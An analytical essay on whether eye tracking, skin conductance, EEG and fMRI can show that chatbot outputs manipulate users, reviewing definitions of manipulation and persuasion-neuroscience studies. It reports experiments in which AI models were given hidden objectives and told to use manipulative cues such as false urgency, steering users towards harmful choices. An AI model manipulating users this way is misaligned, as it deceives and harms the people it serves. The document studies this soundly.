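# Can physiological or neural measures validly show that AI outputs manipulate users?

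## What counts as manipulation and what the instruments record

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving, pressuring or bypassing a person's judgement. It is one part of persuasion, which covers any attempt, honest or not, to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text) now persuade people every day, and some of the companies that build them test for manipulation. Researchers usually test for it by asking people what they believe before and after a conversation, or by looking at what they choose. Others record eye movements, fingertip sweating, and heart and brain activity, because people often can't report accurately what influenced them, especially when someone has tried to hide it.

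Suppose a user asks a shopping chatbot about a year's subscription to a language course, and the chatbot answers and adds that the half-price offer ends tonight. The user sees the same thing on the screen whether the offer really ends tonight or will still be there next month.

Few people would dispute that the false version is manipulation. The European Union (2005) lists false claims that an offer will last only a very limited time among the commercial practices that are unfair in all circumstances. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) include false urgency among the eight manipulative cues they look for in a chatbot's replies. The true version looks like ordinary, useful information, but whether it always is depends on the definition of manipulation.

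### Rival definitions

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the most influential definition in debates about technology. It defines manipulation as hidden influence, in which someone intentionally and covertly steers another person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. "Hidden" means that the target isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Strictly speaking, an attempt succeeds only if the target stays unaware, because people who know about an influence can allow for it as they do for any other. Deception, as in the false deadline example, is a special case of manipulation, since planting a false belief is one way to hide an influence.

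Much everyday manipulation is open, though. Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* borrows a case in which a father tells his daughter that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She may see what he is doing and still feel guilty and cancel the trip. Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, a car salesman's scheme counts as manipulation only when the customer fails to see through it. He thinks the test should be the salesman's conduct, not the customer's reaction. This second objection matters more for physiological and neural measures, which record the target's reactions.

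Other accounts define manipulation by its effect on reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) distinguishes a literal version, on which manipulation bypasses deliberation, from looser ones. Subliminal advertising is popularly thought to bypass deliberation, but hardly anything in ordinary life does. Even the false deadline doesn't, because the user thinks about it, and does so sensibly given what they believe. The looser versions therefore require only that manipulation damage deliberation. Joseph Raz wrote that it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions", and Massimo Renzo holds that it intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to the reasons they have. Akbulut and colleagues use a definition of this kind. Such definitions have difficulty with graphic smoking warnings, which also work on feeling more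 than on argument but which few people would call manipulative.

Distinguishing acceptable appeals to feeling from manipulative ones requires a standard for what people should feel or believe. Robert Noggle, Claudia Mills and Anne Barnhill offer such standards in their different versions of the trickery account, which holds that a manipulator tries to give the target a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, guilt out of proportion to the offence, or attention fixed on a detail that hardly matters. Barnhill adds that the result typically goes against the target's self-interest.

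Nagging and emotional blackmail don't require trickery, and are most naturally understood as pressure. In their 1986 work on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who lets a patient know that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient is unconvinced but takes it, feeling a little intimidated. Most philosophers who explain manipulation as pressure claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate. Joel Rudinow had set a narrower condition in 1978, that pressure is manipulative when the influencer aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition of manipulation as covert influence towards a hidden objective, often by exploiting biases and emotional vulnerabilities for gain. This is close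 to a combination of Rudinow's condition about weakness and Barnhill's about self-interest.

Klenk's own account leaves out the target's condition. Someone manipulates if they want another person to do, think or feel something, and choose their method without regard to whether it reveals to that person any reasons for doing so. He first called this carelessness, then renamed it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* because readers kept picturing a lazy manipulator instead of a scheming one. On this account, the true deadline can be manipulative too, if the seller would have had the chatbot announce a deadline whether or not one existed.

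The accounts differ in whom they are about:

| Account | Condition on the influencer | Condition on the message or method | Condition on the person influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Intends to steer the decision covertly | Exploits a weakness in decision-making | Stays unaware |
| Subverting reason (Renzo; Akbulut and colleagues) | Acts deliberately | Gets around or degrades reasoning | Responds less well to reasons |
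| Trickery (Noggle, Mills, Barnhill) | On some versions, regards the induced state as faulty | Misleads | Acquires, or is meant to acquire, a faulty belief, emotion or focus; for Barnhill, usually against self-interest |
| Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | Tries to control the choice | Attaches a cost to refusing | Finds refusal awkward or difficult |
| Exploited weakness (Rudinow) | Supposes a weakness and aims at it | Deceives or plays on the weakness | None for an attempt |
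| Carelessness (Klenk) | Wants an effect, disregards whether the method reveals reasons | None beyond its use | None |

A camera or electrode that records the user can provide direct evidence only about the last column. Klenk deliberately leaves that column blank, saying that his account covers manipulative action and does not explain what it is to be manipulated. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen hold that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions and that cases merely resemble one another to varying degrees. If they are right, there is no sharp boundary that a yes-or-no detector could use to classify cases.

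### When the influencer is an AI system

These definitions were developed to describe people, and most of them refer to what the manipulator intends or cares about. A chatbot may have no intentions or concerns. The company selling the language course might have trained its chatbot using data on which replies led to sales. If replies with a deadline sold better, the chatbot would learn to produce deadlines, even though no employee decided to lie.

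Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, wrote about this kind of case. They set out four properties that a definition might draw on:

- **Incentive.** Changing people would raise the reward, or lower the loss, that the system gets in training.
- **Intent.** One can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Carroll and colleagues stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind.
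- **Covertness.** The person is unaware, to some degree, of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm.** On one proposal they discuss, the person would have been better off overall without the system's action.

Incentive, intent, covertness and harm are each awkward to use as criteria for manipulation. A system can have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it, and a system with random settings could manipulate by chance without any incentive. Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent, but if it isn't required, a system that stumbles once on a covert and harmful trick while trying things at random counts as a manipulator. Researchers could test for covertness by asking users whether they noticed the influence, but the question may prompt them to say yes. To assess harm, they would have to judge which changes are good for people and guess how those people would have changed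 anyway. Carroll and colleagues concluded in 2023 that even researchers with access to a model's internals had no broadly accepted method for demonstrating manipulation.

Most later work has adopted a single definition. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour in long chatbot conversations, cites that paper for a definition combining covertness, interference with rational deliberation and the manipulator's predefined goals, although the paper offered separate axes rather than a single definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation less restrictively, as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and allows that AI content may have manipulative effects that nobody intended.

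The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to classify the influence of AI systems that lack intent. One can deny that manipulation requires intent, or hold that it does and accept that these systems do not manipulate. One can also say that they manipulate in a looser sense, or that their influence is merely "manipulation-like". Another option is to apply Klenk's test, either to the system, by asking whether the way it operates embodies any concern for people's reasons, or to a designer who took too little care. Klenk's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* limits the question to influence that is not accidental, which still includes the influence of recommender systems and generative AI.

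The choice of definition determines where to look for evidence. To find out whether the shopping chatbot states deadlines regardless of whether they are true, an investigator would examine its training and instructions and check what it writes when no offer exists. None of this evidence comes from measuring the user's body or brain.

### Effect, route and verdict

Asking whether a chatbot manipulated a user raises three questions: whether its output changed her, by what route, and whether that route was manipulative. The first question is about message effectiveness, which is how far a message changes belief, preference or behaviour, in one person or across an audience.

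Akbulut and colleagues found that a model can use manipulative cues much more often without having much more effect on people. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, on public policy, investment and health. Some participants talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal; others turned over static cards arguing for one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative cues in one condition, and in another gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. On the policy topics, where they counted cues, 30.3% of replies contained at least one under the first instruction and 8.8% under the second. Yet the two conditions changed beliefs and behaviour to a similar extent in most of the comparisons. Appeals to fear and guilt even went with less change in the direction of the model's goal. The researchers aptly named their outcome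 measure persuasive efficacy, because it picks up both honest and manipulative influence.

In a smaller trial better designed for this purpose, Sabour and colleagues gave 233 people either a neutral assistant or one with a hidden objective. In scenarios about emotional problems, people moved towards a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 12.8% with the neutral one. The comparison shows that the assistant affected people's choices, and its hidden objective is strong evidence that the effect was manipulation. Asking the users would have revealed little, since 86.4% found the manipulative assistant helpful in these scenarios, against 87.1% for the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, however, 28.9% of those who met an assistant equipped with psychological tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. On the strict hidden-influence account, anyone who recognised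 the assistant's ulterior motive would not count as successfully manipulated, even if they then chose the harmful option.

Neither study recorded what happened inside people between reading a reply and making a choice. This is the question of route, which bodily measures might help answer. The user who buys the language course tonight may have believed the deadline and calmly brought forward a purchase she had planned. She may instead have felt hurried and stopped comparing prices, or she may never have read the line about the deadline. All three can happen whether the deadline is true or false.

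### What each instrument records

An **eye tracker** shines near-infrared light at the face and films the eyes. Software works out the direction of gaze from the position of the light's reflection on the cornea relative to the centre of the pupil. Common trackers take from about sixty to over a thousand pictures a second, so the delay is negligible. During reading, the eyes jump along the line and rest at each stop for roughly a quarter of a second. Researchers treat the stops, their length and their order as a record of attention. In the deadline case, the tracker would show whether the user's gaze reached the sentence, and whether it then returned to the price or went straight to the payment button. It would not show what she made of the sentence, because people linger on text that interests them and on text that confuses them.

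The same camera can measure **pupil size**. Pupils constrict in bright light and when the eyes focus on something near, and they widen with arousal and mental effort (Mathôt, 2018, *Pupillometry*). According to *Standards in Pupillography*, short-lived changes occur in the one to two seconds after a distinct event. Researchers usually subtract the average size over the last half-second or second before the event. More recent research finds that pupils widen at arousing material whether it is pleasant or not. Earlier studies suggested that they widen at pleasant things and shrink at unpleasant ones, and some found more widening for products and advertisements that sold better. *Beyond Self-Report*, a review of such methods in consumer research, reports doubts about the reliability of that earlier work and adds that the widening may have reflected interest, deeper processing or arousal instead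 of liking. Light is a constant confound, since a bright banner around the deadline would shrink the pupil by itself.

**Skin conductance** depends on sweat, which changes the electrical properties of the skin. *Biosensing and Actuation* describes passing a weak current between two electrodes and separating the signal into a slowly drifting level and quicker responses on top of it. *Emotion, attention and stress regulation as markers of resilience*, a study of Israeli soldiers, used fingertip electrodes and looked for responses that began one to four seconds after a startling stimulus. By then, a user reading at normal speed may have moved on to the next sentence. Researchers take the responses to indicate arousal, and the physiology partly supports this. *Integrating Biosignals Measurement in Virtual Reality Environments for Anxiety Detection* notes that skin conductance reflects only the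 sympathetic branch of the autonomic nervous system, which readies the body for action. But the sweat glands also respond to heat, and conductance rises with both excitement about a bargain and worry about missing it.

Researchers measure **heart rate** with electrodes on the chest, which pick up the electrical signal of each beat, or with a light sensor on the finger or wrist, which detects the pulse of blood. Either method gives one measurement per beat, and changes after an event unfold over several seconds. The parasympathetic branch of the autonomic nervous system can slow the heart within a beat or two, while the sympathetic branch speeds it up more gradually. Researchers often take a brief slowing as a sign that something has caught the person's attention, and a sustained rise as a sign of stress or effort. Movement, speech and breathing also change heart rate.

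**EEG** (electroencephalography) uses electrodes on the scalp to record voltages of tens of millionths of a volt, produced when many neurons near the brain's surface are active together. It tracks brain activity to within milliseconds but locates it only roughly. Researchers use particular waves after an event, and the strength of particular rhythms, as signs of attention, surprise or mental workload. Because the signal is tiny, and a blink produces a larger one, they usually average over dozens of repetitions, which they can't do when a chatbot announces its deadline only once.

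**fMRI** (functional magnetic resonance imaging) measures neural activity indirectly. Active brain tissue draws in more oxygen-rich blood, which has different magnetic properties from oxygen-poor blood, and the scanner detects the difference in cubes of tissue two or three millimetres across. The blood response peaks around five seconds after the neural activity. Researchers compare the signal between conditions and take areas where it is stronger in one condition, such as regions associated with valuing things or thinking about oneself, to be more involved in that condition. The person has to lie still in a loud, narrow tube, so fMRI studies of persuasion tend to use short messages on a screen, which are quite different from an ordinary chat.

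With all of these instruments, a study that reports attention, arousal or valuation is inferring a mental process from a physical quantity. This is called reverse inference, and much of the dispute is about when it is sound.

### Ground truth and validity

Ground truth is the reference answer against which other tests are scored. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model flag manipulative cues in conversations and assessed its performance with 5,401 human annotations, so human judgement was the ground truth. Giving bodily recordings that role is a strong proposal, because it means the annotators are wrong wherever they disagree with the recording.

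To count as evidence of manipulation, a measure must be valid. One kind of validity is construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. Skin conductance is a good measure of sympathetic arousal. Researchers can't judge whether it also measures manipulation until they specify which kind they mean, because a recording that is relevant to manipulation as hidden influence may be irrelevant to manipulation as carelessness.

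A measure has discriminant validity if it stays low when something similar but different is present. The two deadlines test this severely because the honest and manipulative messages are worded identically. Incremental validity is how much a measure improves prediction beyond cheaper measures such as questionnaires or choices. An fMRI study has to add a good deal to be worth its cost. External validity is whether a result holds for other people and settings. Results about AI influence generalize poorly even in studies that don't use a scanner. Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 pairwise comparisons.

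The most ambitious view is that brain and body responses track influence more accurately than people's own accounts do, and could become the ground truth for deciding whether an AI output manipulated someone. A more modest view is that they are partial evidence about particular steps, such as noticing a warning, being moved by it or working hard to resist it, and that investigators must combine them with facts about the message and the system behind it. Sceptics reply that the recordings mainly lend scientific authority to a verdict based on other grounds.

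## The case for ground truth: brain responses that predict persuasion

People are often wrong about what influenced them. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case in their 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one experiment, they set out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked passers-by which was best. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

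The same could happen with the shopping chatbot. A user who bought the language course because of the deadline might sincerely say that she had wanted to learn Portuguese for years, and a questionnaire would then show no effect of the deadline. This problem is unavoidable on the hidden-influence account, and questionnaires would work worst against the most skilful manipulators.

Researchers who scan people during persuasive messages also have a practical complaint about questionnaires. Cascio, Dal Cin and Falk (2013), in *Health Communications*, point out that asking people how they are processing a message gives them a second task while they are still processing it. Chan, Boksem and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Signals of Video Advertisement Liking*, argue that self-report interferes with the automatic processes it is supposed to measure. A scanner can record a response while the person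 watches. According to Vezich, Falk and Lieberman (2016), in *Persuasion Neuroscience*, some of these responses contain very different information from people's explicit judgements.

Cascio and his co-authors write that neuroimaging is "not a replacement for existing methodologies" and that the most can be learned by combining several. The case for treating brain scans as ground truth for manipulation goes further than these researchers do. It holds that if brain responses predict a message's effect on people better than people's own accounts do, investigators should believe the scan when the two disagree.

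### The sunscreen study

Falk, Berkman and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting Persuasion-Induced Behavior Change From the Brain*, tested whether a brain response could predict behaviour that people had failed to predict for themselves. They recruited ten women and ten men, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who did not use sunscreen every day. Each participant lay in an fMRI scanner while seeing and hearing slides from public service announcements about why sunscreen matters. The researchers asked about their attitudes to sunscreen and how much they intended to use it over the next week, and gave them a bag of gifts that included sunscreen towelettes. A week later they telephoned without warning and asked on how many days each person had used sunscreen. Only about half had used it as often as they had said they would, according to Discover's *Can a Brain Scan Predict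 Your Behavior Better Than You Can?*

The researchers had chosen one brain region in advance, part of the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which tends to be active when people think about themselves and their preferences. Choosing in advance matters because searching the whole brain for the strongest correlation produces an inflated one. The stronger a person's response in this region during the messages, the more their sunscreen use rose in the following week. The correlation was 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

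A correlation with behaviour would be of little use if the questionnaires already provided the same information. To check, the researchers built a predictive model on ten of the participants and tested it on the other ten. They repeated this for all of the more than 180,000 ways of dividing twenty people into two halves, according to the university's press release, *Neuroscientists can predict your behavior better than you can* (Wolpert, 2010). On average, activity in the region predicted 23% of the variance in how much people changed their behaviour, beyond what attitudes and intentions had predicted. Matthew Lieberman, the senior author, said that stated intentions correctly predicted behaviour for fewer than half of the people, while activity in the brain region could predict it for about three-quarters.

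This was the first fMRI study to predict complex real-world behaviour days ahead, and its result was striking but fragile. A correlation of 0.49 in twenty people has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.77. The 180,000 divisions don't reduce this uncertainty, because they all split the same twenty people.

Sunscreen use was also self-reported by phone, and no one observed it. The study therefore showed that a scan could improve on one kind of self-report, participants' forecasts, when judged against another, their later recall of the past week. That is a sensible test, because people can usually recall last week better than they can foresee next week.

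Failing to predict one's own behaviour also differs from failing to recognise what influenced it, which is the failure Nisbett and Wilson described. Someone may know that the announcements moved her and still wrongly predict that she will use the towelettes. The study therefore supports a narrower premise than the ground-truth view needs. It suggests that people misjudge what they will do, but leaves open whether a scan can reveal an influence they failed to notice.

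Falk and Lieberman claimed to predict how effective messages would be and never mentioned manipulation. They proposed "neural focus groups", in which a health agency or advertiser would test messages on a few people in scanners to learn how millions might react. Falk suspected that the most effective messages make people feel "This is about me". Public announcements about sunscreen are a clear case of honest persuasion, so the brain response that she and her colleagues found accompanied persuasion by honest messages.

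### Pooling sixteen studies

A claim about persuasion in general needs many more people and topics. In *Brain activity explains message effectiveness*, Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2025) pooled raw data from 16 fMRI datasets, with 572 participants, 739 messages and 21,688 trials. The messages included health campaigns, crowdfunding appeals, film trailers and YouTube videos. The team reanalysed the data in one consistent way, which they call a mega-analysis. This avoids some of the problems with averaging published results from laboratories that used different methods.

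The team measured effectiveness in two ways. For people in the scanner, the measure was usually their own report of how much they liked a message or whether they intended to change their behaviour. For large audiences who saw the same messages outside the scanner, it was behaviour such as clicks on web banners, money donated or video views. Predicting a large audience's behaviour from a few people's brain responses is called neuroforecasting.

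The main analysis concerned two brain systems. The reward system includes the nucleus accumbens and the ventral tegmental area, small structures deep in the brain involved in anticipating something valuable. The mentalizing system, involved in working out what people think and feel, includes the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporal poles. The people scanned showed more activity in these systems for more effective messages, whether effectiveness was measured in those same people or in large audiences.

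The relationship was weak. Scholz, Chan and Falk told Dolan (2026), in *Neuroimaging data reveals a “common currency” for effective communication*, that it roughly corresponds to a Cohen's d of 0.22 for large audiences. Cohen's d expresses the difference between two groups' averages in units of the spread within the groups, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. If someone split messages into a more effective half and a less effective half and drew one from each at random, a d of 0.22 means the more effective message would produce the stronger brain response about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An effect of this size can interest a theorist, or an advertiser choosing among hundreds of drafts, but it is far too small to establish what one message did.

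The average also hides differences between domains. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick* reports that brain activity tracked effectiveness more closely in some contexts than in others, and that the reason can't yet be explained. The participants viewed finished videos, texts and images, and no one knows whether a conversation with a chatbot would resemble the contexts where the link was stronger or those where it was weaker.

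The finding that most helps the ground-truth view is that mentalizing activity predicted how large audiences responded even after the analysis accounted for what the scanned participants had said about the messages. Scholz, Chan and Falk describe this as "hidden" information that participants didn't realise they were feeling or didn't mention. Not mentioning a feeling is very different from not realising it, however. Somebody who watches a video may be fully aware of thinking how much her sister would enjoy it, but have no place to report it if the questionnaire asks only whether she liked the video. The scans improved on the questions the researchers asked, but a better question might have captured some of the same information at much lower cost.

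In an exploratory analysis, activity in brain regions associated with emotion correlated with messages' success in large audiences but did not predict how the scanned people themselves responded. Scholz suggests that basic emotional and interpersonal reactions may be similar across people, and so generalize better from a small sample to a large audience. What one person says about a message would depend more on individual tastes and circumstances, which could mask the shared reaction.

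That explanation is plausible, but the type of response also differed. The scanned people mostly gave ratings, while the large audiences clicked, donated or watched. Emotion may lead people to click on things they wouldn't rate highly, so the contrast may come from the type of response rather than the size of the audience. Either way, brain activity can help forecast what a crowd will do without revealing anything about how the message affected the person in the scanner. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot manipulated a particular user needs to know how it affected that user.

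Even the results for individuals depend on self-report, because the researchers judged the scans against the scanned people's own ratings. Chan and colleagues also relied on self-report when they examined brain responses from 113 people in two countries to 85 video advertisements. They used Neurosynth, software that draws on a large collection of published brain-imaging results, to estimate which psychological processes each advertisement triggered. They then tested whether those estimates predicted how much people said they liked the advertisement.

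### Sales, trailers and investor pitches

Sales data avoid this dependence on what people say. *Predicting Advertising Success Beyond Traditional Measures* (Venkatraman, Dimoka and colleagues, 2015) compared most of the available instruments on the same task. The researchers recorded eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance, EEG and fMRI responses to 30-second advertisements, and gave people conventional questionnaires. The outcome was each advertisement's elasticity, roughly how much sales rise when a company runs it more. In Fuqua School of Business' *Brain Scans Help Predict Ad Success*, one of the researchers called it "the first study that maps actual performance in the marketplace" with several such measures.

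Of the bodily measures, fMRI added the most explanatory power to the questionnaires. Venkatraman and colleagues call activity in the ventral striatum, the part of the reward system that contains the nucleus accumbens, the strongest predictor of the market's response. *Beyond Self-Report* instead describes the questionnaires as having the strongest effect and the ventral striatum as adding to them. The two descriptions are compatible if the first refers only to the neural and bodily measures. In that case, the questionnaires would have been the better choice if only one source could be used.

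The cheaper instruments were weaker predictors. Eye tracking and EEG predicted sales response when the analysis left out the questionnaires, which suggests that people could have told the researchers much of what these instruments picked up. *Beyond Self-Report* mentions no comparable success for heart rate or skin conductance. This makes research on chatbots harder, because people can use only the weaker instruments during an ordinary chat.

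Other researchers have had more success with EEG. Boksem and Smidts (2015), in *Brain responses to movie trailers predict individual preferences for movies*, recorded EEG while people watched film trailers and related the recordings to the viewers' preferences and the films' commercial success. They consider neural measures worth having only if they significantly increase predictive power beyond that of conventional measures, which is a reasonable standard for the whole field.

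In *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data*, a small group watched entrepreneurs pitch to investors. The researchers calculated frontal alpha asymmetry, the difference in the strength of a brain rhythm of about ten cycles a second between the left and right sides of the front of the head. Psychologists often take this asymmetry as a sign of wanting to approach something. It correlated at 0.66 with the money the entrepreneurs later raised, while the viewers' predictions of who would get a deal correlated at 0.46. The asymmetry still predicted funding when the model included those predictions.

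The sample is too small to show that brain responses predicted funding better than the viewers' judgement did. The probabilities reported alongside these correlations imply only about 14 pitches, and with so few, a correlation of 0.66 is compatible with a true value between roughly 0.2 and 0.9, a range that includes the viewers' 0.46. The outcome was funds raised in this study and sales in the study of advertisements, and the researchers did not claim to detect manipulation in either. Raising money does not by itself show manipulation, because a pitch can succeed when the business is good.

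### The anti-smoking banners

Predicting clicks on anti-smoking banners was a tougher test of the method, and the result went against the usual account of reward. *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources* (Schmälzle, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) studied 23 animated web banners from EX, a national campaign in the United States. Internet users had seen them more than 135 million times. Each banner invited smokers to click through to a website with help for quitting, and between 0.08% and 0.57% of views led to a click. The researchers dropped one banner that had appeared far less often than the rest and tried to predict how the other 22 would rank.

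The study had usable scans from 42 smokers who watched the banners. For each banner, the researchers averaged the brain activity of all 42 and compared the average with three neural signatures. A neural signature is a weighted pattern of brain activity trained to predict a mental state and tested on new people. One signature tracked the negative emotion people feel when they look at unpleasant pictures, another tracked positive emotion, and the third tracked how vividly people imagine a scene. A separate group of 44 smokers, recruited online and paid a small amount, rated the same banners.

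The more the average brain response to a banner resembled the negative-emotion signature, the fewer clicks the banner had received (a correlation of −0.66). The same was true of the vividness signature (−0.53). Activity in the reward regions from earlier studies barely correlated with clicks (−0.14 for the ventral striatum and −0.05 for the ventromedial prefrontal cortex).

The more strongly the online raters agreed that a banner had made them vividly imagine reasons not to quit, the fewer clicks it tended to get. This correlation (−0.81) was stronger than that of any brain measure. Adding the vividness signature to these ratings raised the share of variation in clicks that the model explained from 65% to 73%. Adding the negative-emotion signature to ratings of negative emotion raised it from 33% to 45%, though this improvement narrowly missed statistical significance. These figures measure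 fit to the same 22 banners used to build the models, and adding a predictor nearly always improves fit, so the gain on new banners could be smaller.

The banners that provoked the strongest negative responses had the weakest effects, possibly because smokers reacted defensively or scrolled on to something more pleasant. Akbulut and colleagues saw something similar with chatbots' appeals to fear and guilt. Anyone who treated strong negative emotion as a sign of successful influence would have ranked these banners in roughly the reverse order of their effectiveness.

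The researchers' unit of analysis was the banner, and they had to average 42 people's responses to get a usable number for each one. A sentence in which a chatbot states a deadline could be tested similarly by showing it to 40 people in a scanner. This would estimate how the sentence affects people like them, but not how it affected the user who first received it in a conversation that nobody else had.

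### When the same response goes with opposite results

Averaging responses across people also relies on a given response meaning much the same in everyone. Ahn, Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that this may not be true in *Baseline physical activity moderates brain–behaviour relationships in response to framed health messages*. They combined four fMRI studies of messages encouraging exercise. Some messages described the benefits of being active, such as having more energy, and others described the dangers of being inactive, such as diabetes or an early death. Participants wore step counters or motion sensors for about a week before the scan and for one to four weeks afterwards. This recorded behaviour much more reliably than a phone call, although in two of the studies people copied their daily step counts into a paper log.

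The team looked at five brain regions involved in emotion, valuation and motivation. Among people who were already active, those whose regions responded more strongly to the warnings later exercised more. Among less active people, those whose regions responded more strongly to the benefits later exercised more. A strong response to a warning therefore predicted more exercise only in people who were already active, so a researcher would have needed to know how active someone was to interpret it.

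Brain scanning would also be hard to use as a routine reference test because it fails for many volunteers. The four studies recruited 366 people, and the final analysis included 240. At least 73 people, about a fifth of those recruited, were lost because they moved too much in the scanner, the equipment failed, or they turned out during the session to be unable to stay in the machine, for instance because of claustrophobia.

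Ahn and colleagues predicted physical activity, and they recommend tailoring health messages to the person. This is benign in their setting, but it illustrates that success in this field usually means finding a better way to change people's behaviour.

### Propaganda and disguised persuasion

The messages in these studies were mostly health advice and advertising. *Intersubject correlations in reward and mentalizing brain circuits separately predict persuasiveness* (Cohen, Leong and colleagues, 2024) used recruitment videos from the Islamist group ISIS, which are closer to what most people would call manipulation. Four videos told heroic stories about ordinary people achieving personal glory, and four were social, stressing the duty to protect Muslim communities under attack.

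Cohen and colleagues measured inter-subject correlation, which is how closely activity in a region of one viewer's brain follows the average activity in that region across the other viewers during a video. High values mean that the video drives the response similarly across viewers. The team scanned 46 people and collected ratings from the last 34. Higher persuasiveness ratings were associated with closer matching in the ventral striatum for the heroic videos, and in the mentalizing network, particularly its dorsomedial prefrontal part, for the social videos.

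Ventral striatum activity modestly improved the best model based on questionnaires alone. Its standardized coefficient, which puts different predictors on a common scale, was 0.11, compared with 0.35 for narrative transportation, a short set of questions about how absorbed people felt in the story. The method of matching brains also doesn't work everywhere. In the study of investor pitches, a similar measure had almost no correlation with funding (0.13).

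Participants rated "persuasiveness" by how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that "This video would help the militant group recruit". They did this after watching the video a second time, outside the scanner. They were guessing about its effect on other people, so a viewer disgusted by a video could still give it a 7. Cohen and colleagues call their results exploratory and say that they identify possible mechanisms by which extremists recruit, but no one in the study was recruited or measurably moved towards joining. The videos may well have been manipulative, but the ratings didn't measure that, and the study had no honest recruitment videos for comparison.

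An older experiment is closer to hidden influence, though its topics were much milder. Yomogida, Matsumoto and colleagues (2017), in *The Neural Basis of Changing Social Norms through Persuasion*, scanned 27 Japanese students while they read short arguments, for example that using a mobile phone on a train is fine, or that humans have no free will. The students believed they were rating how interesting some trivia was, in the style of a popular television programme. They rated their agreement with 100 statements beforehand and again afterwards, wearing an ordinary pulse sensor that they believed was a lie detector, which was meant to make them answer honestly. When the researchers asked at the end whether anything had seemed suspicious, everyone said no.

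Arguments about social norms produced more activity than arguments about other beliefs in the temporal poles, the medial prefrontal cortex and the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes. Activity in another region, the left supramarginal gyrus, varied with how far people moved away from agreeing with a norm. The researchers presented this as an account of how persuasion changes attitudes to norms, and the outcome they measured was again a rating.

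The experimenters concealed their aim from all the students and for both kinds of argument, so the difference in brain activity between arguments about norms and arguments about other beliefs can't show an effect of concealment. The students also read plain facts about Corsica and Galileo, but these weren't meant to persuade, so they can't serve as a comparison with open persuasion. A second group who knew that the messages were meant to change their minds would have helped to isolate the effect of concealment.

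### What the scans were checked against

None of these studies validated a neural measure against manipulation itself. The researchers claimed to predict or explain effectiveness, and many of them hope to make messages more effective. They were asking a different question, so this is not a flaw in their work, but it leaves the ground-truth view without direct evidence.

Treating brain scans as ground truth also poses a problem in principle. To show that scans contain information missing from questionnaires, researchers had to compare both with something they trusted more, such as sales, clicks or step counts. They used this behaviour as the ground truth and scored both against it. If a scan had predicted that a banner would do well and hardly anyone had clicked on it, the researchers would have concluded that the scan was wrong.

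A defender of the ground-truth view can point to medicine, where doctors treat high blood pressure without waiting for a stroke because earlier studies followed people long enough to link the two. By the same reasoning, once researchers have tied a brain response to an outcome, others can rely on that response when the outcome is slow to appear or impossible to observe. Covert influence on beliefs is often impossible to observe, so it would be a natural use for such a marker.

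The analogy is fair, provided the earlier studies measured the right outcome. In 2010, Lieberman criticised commercial "neuromarketing" firms for telling clients to activate the amygdala because it is the brain's emotion centre, without checking whether doing so changed anyone's behaviour. He argued that people who want to link brain responses to outcomes "have to measure the outcomes". To apply this to manipulation, researchers would need to collect messages known to be manipulative and others known to be honest, record people's responses to both, and test the resulting marker on new people and messages.

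Before training a marker of manipulation, somebody would have to decide which messages were manipulative. They could do so only from human judgement or from facts about the message and its source, such as whether an offer really ended when the message said it would. Those judgements or facts would be the ground truth. A marker trained on clear cases might help with disputed ones, but people often dispute a case because they define manipulation differently, and the marker would reflect whichever definition its builders had used to pick the clear cases.

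## The case for partial evidence: attention, arousal and effort on deceptive websites

A recording can sometimes settle a dispute about what happened, but not one about what counts as manipulation. Suppose the language course renews automatically at full price after a year, and the company prints this in grey type above the payment button. A user who complains that the company tricked her is claiming that the notice was easy to miss, that she missed it, that she therefore thought she was paying only once, and that she wouldn't have bought the course otherwise. An eye tracker can check whether she missed the notice, but it can't check her other claims or show why the company chose grey type.

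The middle view is that bodily measures should be used alongside other evidence to test single steps like this one, rather than treated as ground truth or dismissed as false authority. The result can also count against the complaint. If the user's gaze moved along the renewal notice word by word and then returned to the price, it would be hard to argue that the company had hidden the notice from her.

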